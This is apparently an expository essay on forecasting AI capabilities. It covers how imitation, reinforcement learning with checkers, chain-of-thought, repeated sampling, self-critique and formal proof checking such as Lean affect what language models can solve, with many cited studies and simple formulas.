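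A model trained to predict text is not necessarily limited to human ability. People post records of games between chess programs that play far better than any human, and a model that predicted those moves perfectly would have to play as well as the programs. People also write up experiments whose results they could not have predicted. Prediction can be harder than writing, because an author may spend a year on a proof that the model has to predict line by line.

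Combining many people's answers can also remove their errors. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer would then beat nearly everyone it learned from. The Maia chess programs, which imitate human players of a given strength, seem to show a mild form of this, because the weaker versions reportedly play better than the people they imitate.

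But averaging does not help with a proof that no one has found. Models can also be better than people at predicting text without being better at solving problems. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that models beat people at guessing the next word of web text, while people remained much better at competition mathematics. Imitation can therefore produce superhuman performance on some tasks, but not necessarily on the task a forecaster cares about.

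### What a perfect predictor would write

Even a model that could prove P != NP might not do so when asked. A text that opens by announcing such a proof usually contains a flawed one, so a perfect predictor would usually write a failed proof like those people write. nost argued that much of a language model's task is to work out which abilities a given writer lacks and to make mistakes where that writer would.

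Suppose a perfect predictor of text assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a text with a given opening contains a valid proof. When prompted with that opening, it will write a valid proof in about one of every 1,000 attempts, even if it could write one every time. A better prompt can raise this rate. If a sentence saying that experts have checked the proof is 100 times as common before valid proofs as before invalid ones, adding it raises the rate to 100/(100 + 999), or about 9%. The sentence helps less if people who write invalid proofs also often claim that experts have checked them.

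In Alexander's tests, the newer GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus's test counts as wrong. But people from New Jersey rarely say in English that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a plausible continuation. When Alexander asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model gave English.

A model that misunderstands a prompt looks less able than it is, but misunderstood prompts can also make the improvement between generations look too large. Larger models are better at guessing what a prompt's writer wants, so some of the apparent gain in ability may come from understanding the question better. Researchers can add to this overestimate by working harder on prompts for the newest model.

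nost's remedy was to train a model on the task itself, so that it has a direct signal of what counts as success, like a mouse that finds food at the end of a maze. The blogger later added that a method from March 2021, which tunes the prompt automatically, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. An open problem offers no solved examples for this.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

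Reinforcement learning with a checker weakens both objections, because it rewards a model for correct answers instead of likely text. If the checker accepts only valid proofs, a convincing imitation of a failed proof scores zero. The model learns that a request for a proof calls for a valid one, which largely solves the elicitation problem for that kind of request. A valid proof also earns the full score even if no human could have written it, so the model is no longer scored on how well it matches human text.

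A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Let p be the original pass rate on a practice problem, let valid answers score one and others zero, and let c be the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between score and penalty then gives:

new pass rate = p × e^(1/c) / (p × e^(1/c) + 1 − p)

When c is 0.1, a pass rate of one in 1,000 rises to about 96%. A pass rate of one in a billion rises only to about 0.002%, and a pass rate of zero stays at zero. Real training only approximates this. The text a model learns from still matters, because it determines which problems the model can begin to practise on.

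A model's output can differ greatly from human writing. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. A pure text predictor asked to continue from the name of the hypothesis would have been unlikely to produce anything like it.

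Häggström calls Alexander's post extraordinarily insightful, and it was insightful about the direction of progress. But Alexander imagined scaling up one kind of training almost infinitely, whereas developers used finite resources and added a new kind of reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test". If Yudkowsky is right, a forecaster comparing generations has to ask how much more compute the next model will get and whether developers can build a checker and a supply of easier practice problems for T.

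## Chain-of-thought and the extra computation it gives a model

A larger training run gives a model more computation. So does letting it write more before it answers, because the model does new computation for every token it writes. Writing more can let a model solve a task it has always failed, without further training.

### Multiplying with and without written steps

A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below. The model goes through the stack once per token, so a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 layers of work in sequence per token, however hard the question is. Wider layers allow more calculations in parallel but do not lengthen the sequence.

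Suppose a user asks for 333 × 301 and wants only the answer, 100,233. The model has to write the leftmost digits first, and these can depend on the rightmost digits of the question. If the question were 333 × 300, the answer would be 99,900, which starts with a different digit and is one digit shorter. Before writing anything, the model has to multiply, add and carry far enough to determine that the total exceeds 100,000.

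With chain-of-thought, it can write this first:

333 × 300 = 99,900

333 × 1 = 333

99,900 + 333 = 100,233

Each line of the multiplication is easy to compute once the earlier lines are written. By the last line, the model can read both partial products from its own text, which serves as its memory. Each output token is fed back in as input, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 100,000 layers of work in sequence. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information, but that is more than enough for a digit and a carry.

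### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference the written steps make. A transformer that answers without them can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in this class if it can be solved by circuits that have a fixed number of layers, use only simple logic gates and majority-vote gates, and grow in size no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

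A shell game with five cups is probably outside TC0. The player gets a long list of swaps and has to say where each cup ends up. Following the swaps one by one is easy, but a longer list takes more steps, and the model's number of layers is fixed. The claim depends on TC0 being smaller than the classes above it, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

For an input of length n, the results are:

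| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Multiplying two numbers |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do | The shell game |
| About n² | Some problems on networks as well | Finding out whether a route exists through one-way streets |
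| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

The table is based on a direct comparison with a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t steps. A Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's t written steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, so a short chain of thought cannot replace a very long computation. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion under different assumptions about numerical precision, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites both results as established.

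The proofs use an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. They show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not produce them. The proofs also concern families of problems whose inputs can grow without limit, whereas an open problem T is a single question. And if P does not equal NP, enough steps to solve every problem in P may still be too few to find proofs. But the theory does explain how a model can fail at a long sequential task whenever it answers directly but succeed when it writes out its work.

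### The prompting experiments of 2022

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems into the prompt, either with the answers alone or with the reasoning written out. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark:

| Model | Parameters | Answers alone | With chain-of-thought |
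|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 series | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 series | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 series | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. The reason may be that errors compound across steps, as described in the discussion of zero scores. If every problem took five independent steps, PaLM's chain-of-thought scores would correspond to getting 53%, 79% and 89% of the steps right. At 53% per step, working through the steps is no better than guessing the answer. On problems with only one step, chain-of-thought did not improve the largest PaLM model's score.

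The researchers also tested whether extra tokens would help regardless of content. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% with answers alone and 14.3% with chain-of-thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The result with dots fits the mechanism, because a fixed row of dots cannot carry an intermediate result from the last layer back to the first.

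Chain-of-thought prompting began to help only at scale, which makes its benefit hard to forecast from smaller models. In their survey of emergence, Wei and colleagues found that it started to help at about 10^23 training operations. Anyone who had tried it only on models below 10 billion parameters would have concluded that it did harm. Pooled fits by Ruan and colleagues later made such gains more predictable, but these predictions again relied on models that already showed some of the effect.

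The prompt mattered too. Two of the researchers tried and failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

### *Faith and Fate*

A year later, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argued that written steps would help transformers only to a limited extent. The paper studied multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem, and drew each calculation as a graph showing which steps depend on which others. For 7 × 49, the graph starts with 7 × 9 = 63 (write 3, carry 6) and 7 × 4 = 28. The next step adds the carried 6 to get 28 + 6 = 34, and the last puts the 34 in front of the written 3 to get 343.

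GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger numbers. To test whether too little training was the cause, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every written step. The researchers kept training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether a general method would appear late, but none did.

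They concluded that the models mostly matched fragments of calculations they had seen before. In one test of multiplying four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so the working cannot have produced them. Models also learned shortcuts, such as getting the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers.

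The paper also argues theoretically that if a model makes an error with probability e at each step and recovers from one with probability at most c, its chance of being right after many steps approaches a limit of at most c/(c + e). This bound is the limit of the recovery formula given earlier in reply to LeCun. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is tiny because they counted only lucky recoveries, in which a wrong input happens to give the right output. A model that rereads and corrects its work has a much larger c.

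*Faith and Fate* concedes that all its tasks belong to a class that transformers can express, and multiplication is in TC0. Later results confirmed that the obstacle was training. In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply two nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy, by starting with the full working and gradually removing it. That September, Deng tested OpenAI's o1 and found that it multiplied numbers of up to nine digits with decent accuracy, while GPT-4o struggled beyond four. The experiments in *Faith and Fate* accurately described the models of 2023, but as a forecast they failed within about a year because they relied on developers continuing to train models in the same way.

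### From a prompt to a trained skill

o1 was the first widely known reasoning model. Its developers no longer relied on a prompt to draw out the reasoning. They applied reinforcement learning to the chain-of-thought itself. This rewards whatever reasoning leads to a correct answer, so habits such as trying a second method or checking a result can spread simply because they pay off. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, points out that models trained like this usually write more tokens, so they also use more computation whenever somebody runs them. Developers now let users adjust the amount with an effort setting.

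The scaling law for loss has no term for this training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tried to supply one using chess, where they could control every stage. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right. Over the range they tested, the score R rose with reinforcement-learning compute C like this:

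R(C) = R0 + B × log10(C/C0)

R0 is the score at a reference amount of compute, C0, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Pretraining loss predicted the score at a given amount of compute, and B was larger for models pretrained on more data. Better pretraining therefore raised both R0 and B. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

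If this holds for much larger models, forecasters could link pretraining to the performance of reasoning models. But the formula covers only the early part of the curve, since no score can rise forever. The researchers also left the hardest puzzles out of their totals because the models rarely solved them.

The study is also relevant to the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could make the model more likely to choose correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. A very low pass rate before reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the model will fail afterwards.

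Developers scaled up reasoning training very quickly at first. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI used ten times as much compute for it in o3 as in o1, which it had released four months earlier. Reasoning training can grow this fast while it uses a small part of the compute budget, but once it uses most of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

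### How accuracy changes with thinking time

A reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens it generates, until accuracy levels off. If a model scored 40% with 1,000 tokens and 55% with 10,000, its expected score with 100,000 would be about 70%. Those last 15 points would take 90,000 more tokens, nine times the number used to reach 55%.

The extra computation also helps outside mathematics. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine models and found that step-by-step work could help on all its tasks, which included calendar planning, navigation and two sets of NP-hard problems. In March 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results suggesting that evaluators had underestimated models on cybersecurity tasks by limiting them to modest amounts of compute. It has since tested models with large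 compute budgets in other fields, including software engineering and mathematics. A model may therefore fail at T only because the tester stopped it too early.

Longer thinking does not always improve accuracy. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports a test on more than 150 web research tasks, in which three of four leading models did no better, or did worse, at higher effort. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash both did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, and FutureSearch's *Anthropic is the only frontier lab where more reasoning helps performance* later found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained. How much longer thinking helps therefore depends on the model and the kind of task, so a forecaster cannot assume that gains measured in mathematics will hold elsewhere.

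Diminishing returns show up when the computation a model uses grows faster than the length of the task. Using a lot of computation on a long task is not in itself a sign of them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that a person also needs twice as many hours for a task twice as long.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To put wrappers and training on one scale, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the gain from a wrapper into training compute. Let C be the compute used to train a model, and let C′ be the compute that a bare model would need to match that model's score with the wrapper. Then:

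compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Davidson and colleagues measure the gain from chain-of-thought by how many times more training compute a model would need to score as well without it. They put the gain on GSM8K at about 9 times, because PaLM with 62 billion parameters and chain-of-thought beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it. On a task of joining the last letters of words, the gain was over 67 times. Chain-of-thought used up to ten times as much computation per answer but required no additional training.

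The figure of 9 is based on which existing model, prompted without chain-of-thought, the model with chain-of-thought could beat. A fitted curve gives higher figures for the two larger models and shows how much the gain depends on scale. PaLM's three GSM8K scores without chain-of-thought lie close to an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. On that curve, adding chain-of-thought was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 0.6 for the smallest model, 60 for the middle one and 190 for the largest.

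This makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose that somebody in 2022 wanted to know when a model would score 57% on GSM8K. From the bare scores, the answer was a model with 190 times the compute of the largest PaLM. If training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, that is about four and a half years away:

delay in years = log10(compute-equivalent gain) / (orders of magnitude of compute per year)

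With chain-of-thought, the existing model had already reached that score.

A curve fitted to three points is unreliable, and these points probably overstate the gain. Davidson and colleagues note that Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which lowered the bare model's performance and inflated the gain. Their estimates were much lower when they used newer models. Gains also vary by task. Giving a model tools such as a calculator and a search engine produced a gain of more than 20-fold on some benchmarks and none on translation. Researchers who publish a new wrapper may also choose benchmarks on which it does well.

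Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) gives the most useful newer estimate. It fits an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models and uses it to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. A comparison of Claude models suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would make each worth a factor of about three.

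These numbers are rough, since outsiders can only guess which ordinary model a reasoning model started from. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning models scored far above the trend for other models. Epoch AI suggests that scores in mathematics improved so much partly because the answers are easy to check.

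The arrival of reasoning models also shows up in broader trends. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. Extending the index's earlier trend would have predicted only about half of the later progress. The timing does not prove that reasoning caused all of the acceleration, but a curve fitted to models that answered directly could not have accounted for any effect of reasoning.

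Multiplying compute by a standard factor for wrappers corrects such a curve only if the gain is the same at every scale, and PaLM's was not. Gains from training methods can also vary with scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from methods that help more as compute grows. A forecaster also can't safely multiply the gains from several wrappers. Three tenfold gains would multiply to 1,000, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain on any one task is much smaller.

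If bare models score zero on a task at every scale tested, C′ cannot be estimated, and Davidson and colleagues accept that the gain then has no meaning. A forecaster can only use a gain measured on similar tasks. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a gain in Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100 makes the predicted date zero to four years earlier. That gain also covers only wrappers that already exist. Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3 in 2020, for example, could not have allowed for chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues described two years later.

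## Repeated attempts, iterative critique and the need for a checker

Instead of letting a model think for longer, a developer can let it start again. If one attempt solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, the coverage, or the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a pass rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of solving the task in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. When the pass rate is small, the chance of solving the task depends almost entirely on the pass rate multiplied by the number of attempts, so making ten times as many attempts helps about as much as a tenfold rise in the pass rate. If each model generation raised the pass rate on some task tenfold, a developer who made 1,000 attempts would solve it about three generations before one who made a single attempt.

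### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Coverage is the share of a benchmark's tasks that at least one attempt solves. Putting the average pass rate into the formula overestimates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose ten tasks have an average pass rate of 10%. If they are all equally hard, 50 attempts at each will solve 99.5% of them. If the model instead solves one task 91% of the time and the other nine 1% of the time, the average is still 10%, but 50 attempts at each will solve about 46%.

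*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per task. *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports on a software agent that had three attempts at each of 29 game tasks. The last column of the table shows what the formula would predict if every task had the average pass rate.

| Model and benchmark | Solved in one attempt | Attempts | Solved at least once | If all tasks were equally hard |
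|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | 100% |
| Software agent, game tasks | 37.9% | 3 | 62.1% | 76% |

The gains were still large. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved more software issues than the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Five attempts by the same model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price.

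Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why coverage grows so slowly. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the tasks with pass rates well above 1/k and failed those with pass rates well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a pass rate below 1/k. If there are many very hard tasks, this share shrinks as a power of k:

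unsolved share ≈ c × k^(−s)

The constants c and s depend on how many tasks have pass rates close to zero. If s is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. On 128 problems from MATH, the researchers confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially even though the average followed a power law.

They also found a way to forecast coverage with less compute, by estimating the distribution of pass rates from a limited number of attempts and then calculating the curve. On simulated data, this reduced the error in the exponent about tenfold compared with extending the curve directly. But the method has to assume something about the tasks that no attempt has solved. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that if some of these tasks have a pass rate of exactly zero, coverage levels off below 100% however many attempts are made.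 Brown and colleagues, for example, found that every Pythia model they tried on CodeContests solved nothing in 10,000 attempts per problem, and suspected that the models had seen too little code in training.

Brown and colleagues found that models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale of attempts. A larger model thus needed fewer attempts than a smaller one to reach the same coverage, by a roughly constant factor. If this held for the next generation, researchers could give today's model many attempts at a benchmark and estimate roughly what share of it the next model will solve in a few attempts. They could not tell from this whether T is in that share.

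Trying several different models can help more than trying one model repeatedly. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge work, reports that 44 tasks were passed by exactly one of the top eight models, only two by all eight, and 110 by none. A forecaster who had tested only one of the models would have counted as unsolved many tasks that another model could already do.

### Picking the right attempt

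Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one attempt is correct, but the correct answer still has to be identified among the attempts. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a separate model trained to score answers (a reward model). Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

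Voting stops helping because it converges on the model's most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Bay and Yearick found that with 256 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer on 88% of a set of 500 MATH problems, but its most common answer was right on only 45%.

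Asking several other models to judge the attempts helps less than asking the same number of independent judges, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which the errors of nine judge models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the standard formula for correlated votes, the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent judges.

### Two rates that govern critique

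Repeated attempts waste whatever a failed attempt got right. Iterative critique tries to keep it, but a revision can also spoil a correct answer. Let a be the chance that a round of critique turns a wrong answer right, and b the chance that it turns a right one wrong. If a share x of the answers is correct before a round, the share afterwards is:

new x = x × (1 − b) + (1 − x) × a

After many rounds, x settles where gains and losses balance, which is at:

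x = a/(a + b)

This has the same form as the recovery formula in the reply to LeCun. If a is 10% and b is 5%, the share correct settles at 67% wherever it starts. If b is zero, the share approaches 100%.

| Rounds of critique | a = 10%, b = 5%, starting at 50% | a = 10%, b = 5%, starting at 80% | a = 10%, b = 0, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 78% | 55% |
| 10 | 63% | 69% | 83% |
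| 50 | 67% | 67% | 99.7% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight language models and eight datasets. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the observed accuracy, and changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

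But the rates are averages over many questions, so the formula has the same weakness as the coverage formula. Critique fixes the easy mistakes first, so a may fall afterwards. Even if b is zero, a question whose own a is zero never gets solved.

### *Self-Refine* and its critics

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, then criticised and revised it for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, its score rose from 15% to 45%. In mathematics, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points.

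Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models reasoned worse after critiquing their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On the everyday-knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains on these benchmarks, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5's to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA.

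The two-rate model explains most of this. A missing word is easy to notice and adding it rarely does harm, so a is high and b is low. In the *Self-Refine* experiments on mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, so both rates were close to zero and the score hardly changed. Huang and colleagues' prompts led to more changes, and GPT-3.5 more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. A model that starts at 95.5% has few wrong answers to fix, so critique will lower its score unless a is more than 21 times b. Stopping revision once the answer is correct sets b to zero. Madaan and colleagues likewise found gains of more than five points in mathematics when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

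Some of the gain in *Self-Refine* came from its prompts. For the sentence-writing task, the critique prompt described the requirements better than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8%, and critique then lowered the score to 75.1%. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0%, while choosing the most common answer scored 88.2%. A test of critique should therefore compare it with other uses of the same computation.

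### Newer models

Newer models still gain little from unaided critique on most tasks. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, each with a checklist for marking the answer, and let them revise over five turns. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points to finish at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from about 19% to 98.4%. That feedback revealed much of the answer, but the contrast suggests that the models found it harder to find faults than to fix them. One exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which improved its answers unaided on the AIME mathematics competition.

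*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) separated the two steps with four-choice questions. Without help, models revised their wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could detect their errors to some extent. Their scores still barely changed, which can happen because most answers were right to begin with. If a model starts at 80%, revises 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and corrects a third of the wrong answers it revises, it loses 1.6 percentage points and gains 1.3.

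The researchers then told the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct one. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, so b fell almost to zero. But they corrected only 17% to 41% of their wrong answers. Guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. Most of these models date from 2024, though Tao and colleagues report the same general pattern for two GPT-5 models.

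Better models do not necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model made fewer errors than the weaker GPT-3.5 but corrected a smaller share of them. Slips in calculation made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of the DeepSeek model's, and a larger share of the DeepSeek model's errors lay in how it had set up the problem. A forecaster who measures the benefit of critique on one generation of models therefore can't assume that the next will gain as much.

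Feedback from outside the model is more useful than feedback from the model itself. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave models the results of running their programs. Reasoning models kept improving over many rounds, while other models often stopped improving after one or two. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system in 2026 based its critique on an outside signal, such as running code or searching for documents.

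### What a checker changes

A perfect checker solves both problems. It picks out the one correct attempt among thousands, and it sets b to zero because the system can stop as soon as an answer passes. The search can then continue until the budget runs out, and finding a solution takes 1/p attempts on average. If an attempt costs $100 and the pass rate p is 0.1%, a solution costs $100,000 on average.

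Real checkers make mistakes, and these matter more as correct answers become rarer. Let f be the share of wrong attempts that a checker accepts, and suppose that it accepts every correct one. Then:

share of accepted attempts that are correct = p/(p + f × (1 − p))

If a checker accepts every correct attempt and 1% of incorrect ones, 99% of the accepted attempts are correct when the model's pass rate is 50%, but only 9% are when it is 0.1%. More attempts do not raise this share, since they produce false successes and real ones in the same proportion. A developer searching for solutions that a model almost never finds therefore needs a checker whose false-positive rate is well below the model's pass rate.

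Software test suites are often unreliable checkers, and they can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results when run again on the same program. On CodeContests, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of 122 problems.

Proof verification in Lean comes much closer to a perfect checker. It works like this:

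1. A person or a model writes the theorem's statement in Lean, using definitions from a shared library.
2. The model writes a proof, usually as a series of commands such as "use induction" or "simplify".
3. Lean expands these commands into a full derivation from axioms and rules of logic.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the derivation and rejects the proof if any step fails.

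The kernel checks a strange or very long proof the same way it checks a familiar one, because the check does not depend on how the model found the proof. When a proof fails, Lean also reports which command failed and what remains to be proved. This gives the model a specific problem to fix, which should raise a. The system can also keep every lemma that has passed, so later revisions cannot break it.

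Lean does not check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, its standard library defines 1/0 as 0, so a careless statement about division may be much easier to prove than the original. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems. Complete Lean certificates covered 42% of them, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A person has to make that comparison, although reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof.

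### Drafts, critics and teams of agents

Many systems write proofs in ordinary language and use a model as the critic. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a fairly simple one:

1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, checks the solution step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the argument.
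3. The model can review this list to remove false alarms.
4. The model revises the solution, and the process returns to step 2.
5. The system accepts a solution only if it passes the check five times, and gives up if serious faults persist.

This system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. When each model instead wrote 32 solutions and chose the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 scored 21.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.1%.

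Differences in setting may explain why critique helped here but failed, unaided, in the earlier studies. A proof shows every step, so a critic has more to examine than it would with only a final answer. The system could also reject a solution and start again, whereas the earlier tests counted whatever answer the model ended with. The extra rounds also let the models use more reasoning tokens. Gemini was limited to 32,768 per query, which Huang and Yang say is too few for a typical Olympiad problem. Their comparison did not hold computation equal, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the critique itself.

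Five checks are much safer than one only if the critic's mistakes are independent. If the critic misses a fatal error 20% of the time, independently on each check, the error survives all five checks about 0.03% of the time. If the critic never recognises a certain kind of error, five checks are no better than one at catching it.

Developers have therefore begun to train critics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to find faults in proofs, with another check on whether the faults are real. This critic then helps to train the model that writes the proofs. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a system based on this work, in which the model writes a pool of solutions and reviews each one several times, scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1. The model picks the solutions with the best average scores, revises them in response to their harshest reviews, and returns them to the pool. It repeats this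 process until a solution gets a perfect score or it reaches the limit on rounds.

Systems for research mathematics add literature search and division of labour. Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a generator, a critic and a reviser. It solved six of ten unpublished research problems in the FirstProof benchmark, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, in which many agents work in parallel and add what they establish to a shared graph of facts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares Danus to a research group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert.

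In Danus, a language model rather than a formal checker decides which facts enter the graph. Even if only 1% of accepted facts are false, a proof that relies on 100 of them will probably include a false one. Critics can also be too strict. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an agent failed in three runs to validate a correct proof by Aletheia. In a later test with more guidance, it marked one step as flawed because a published formula looked different, then withdrew the objection.

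### When a wrapper can reach an unsolved task

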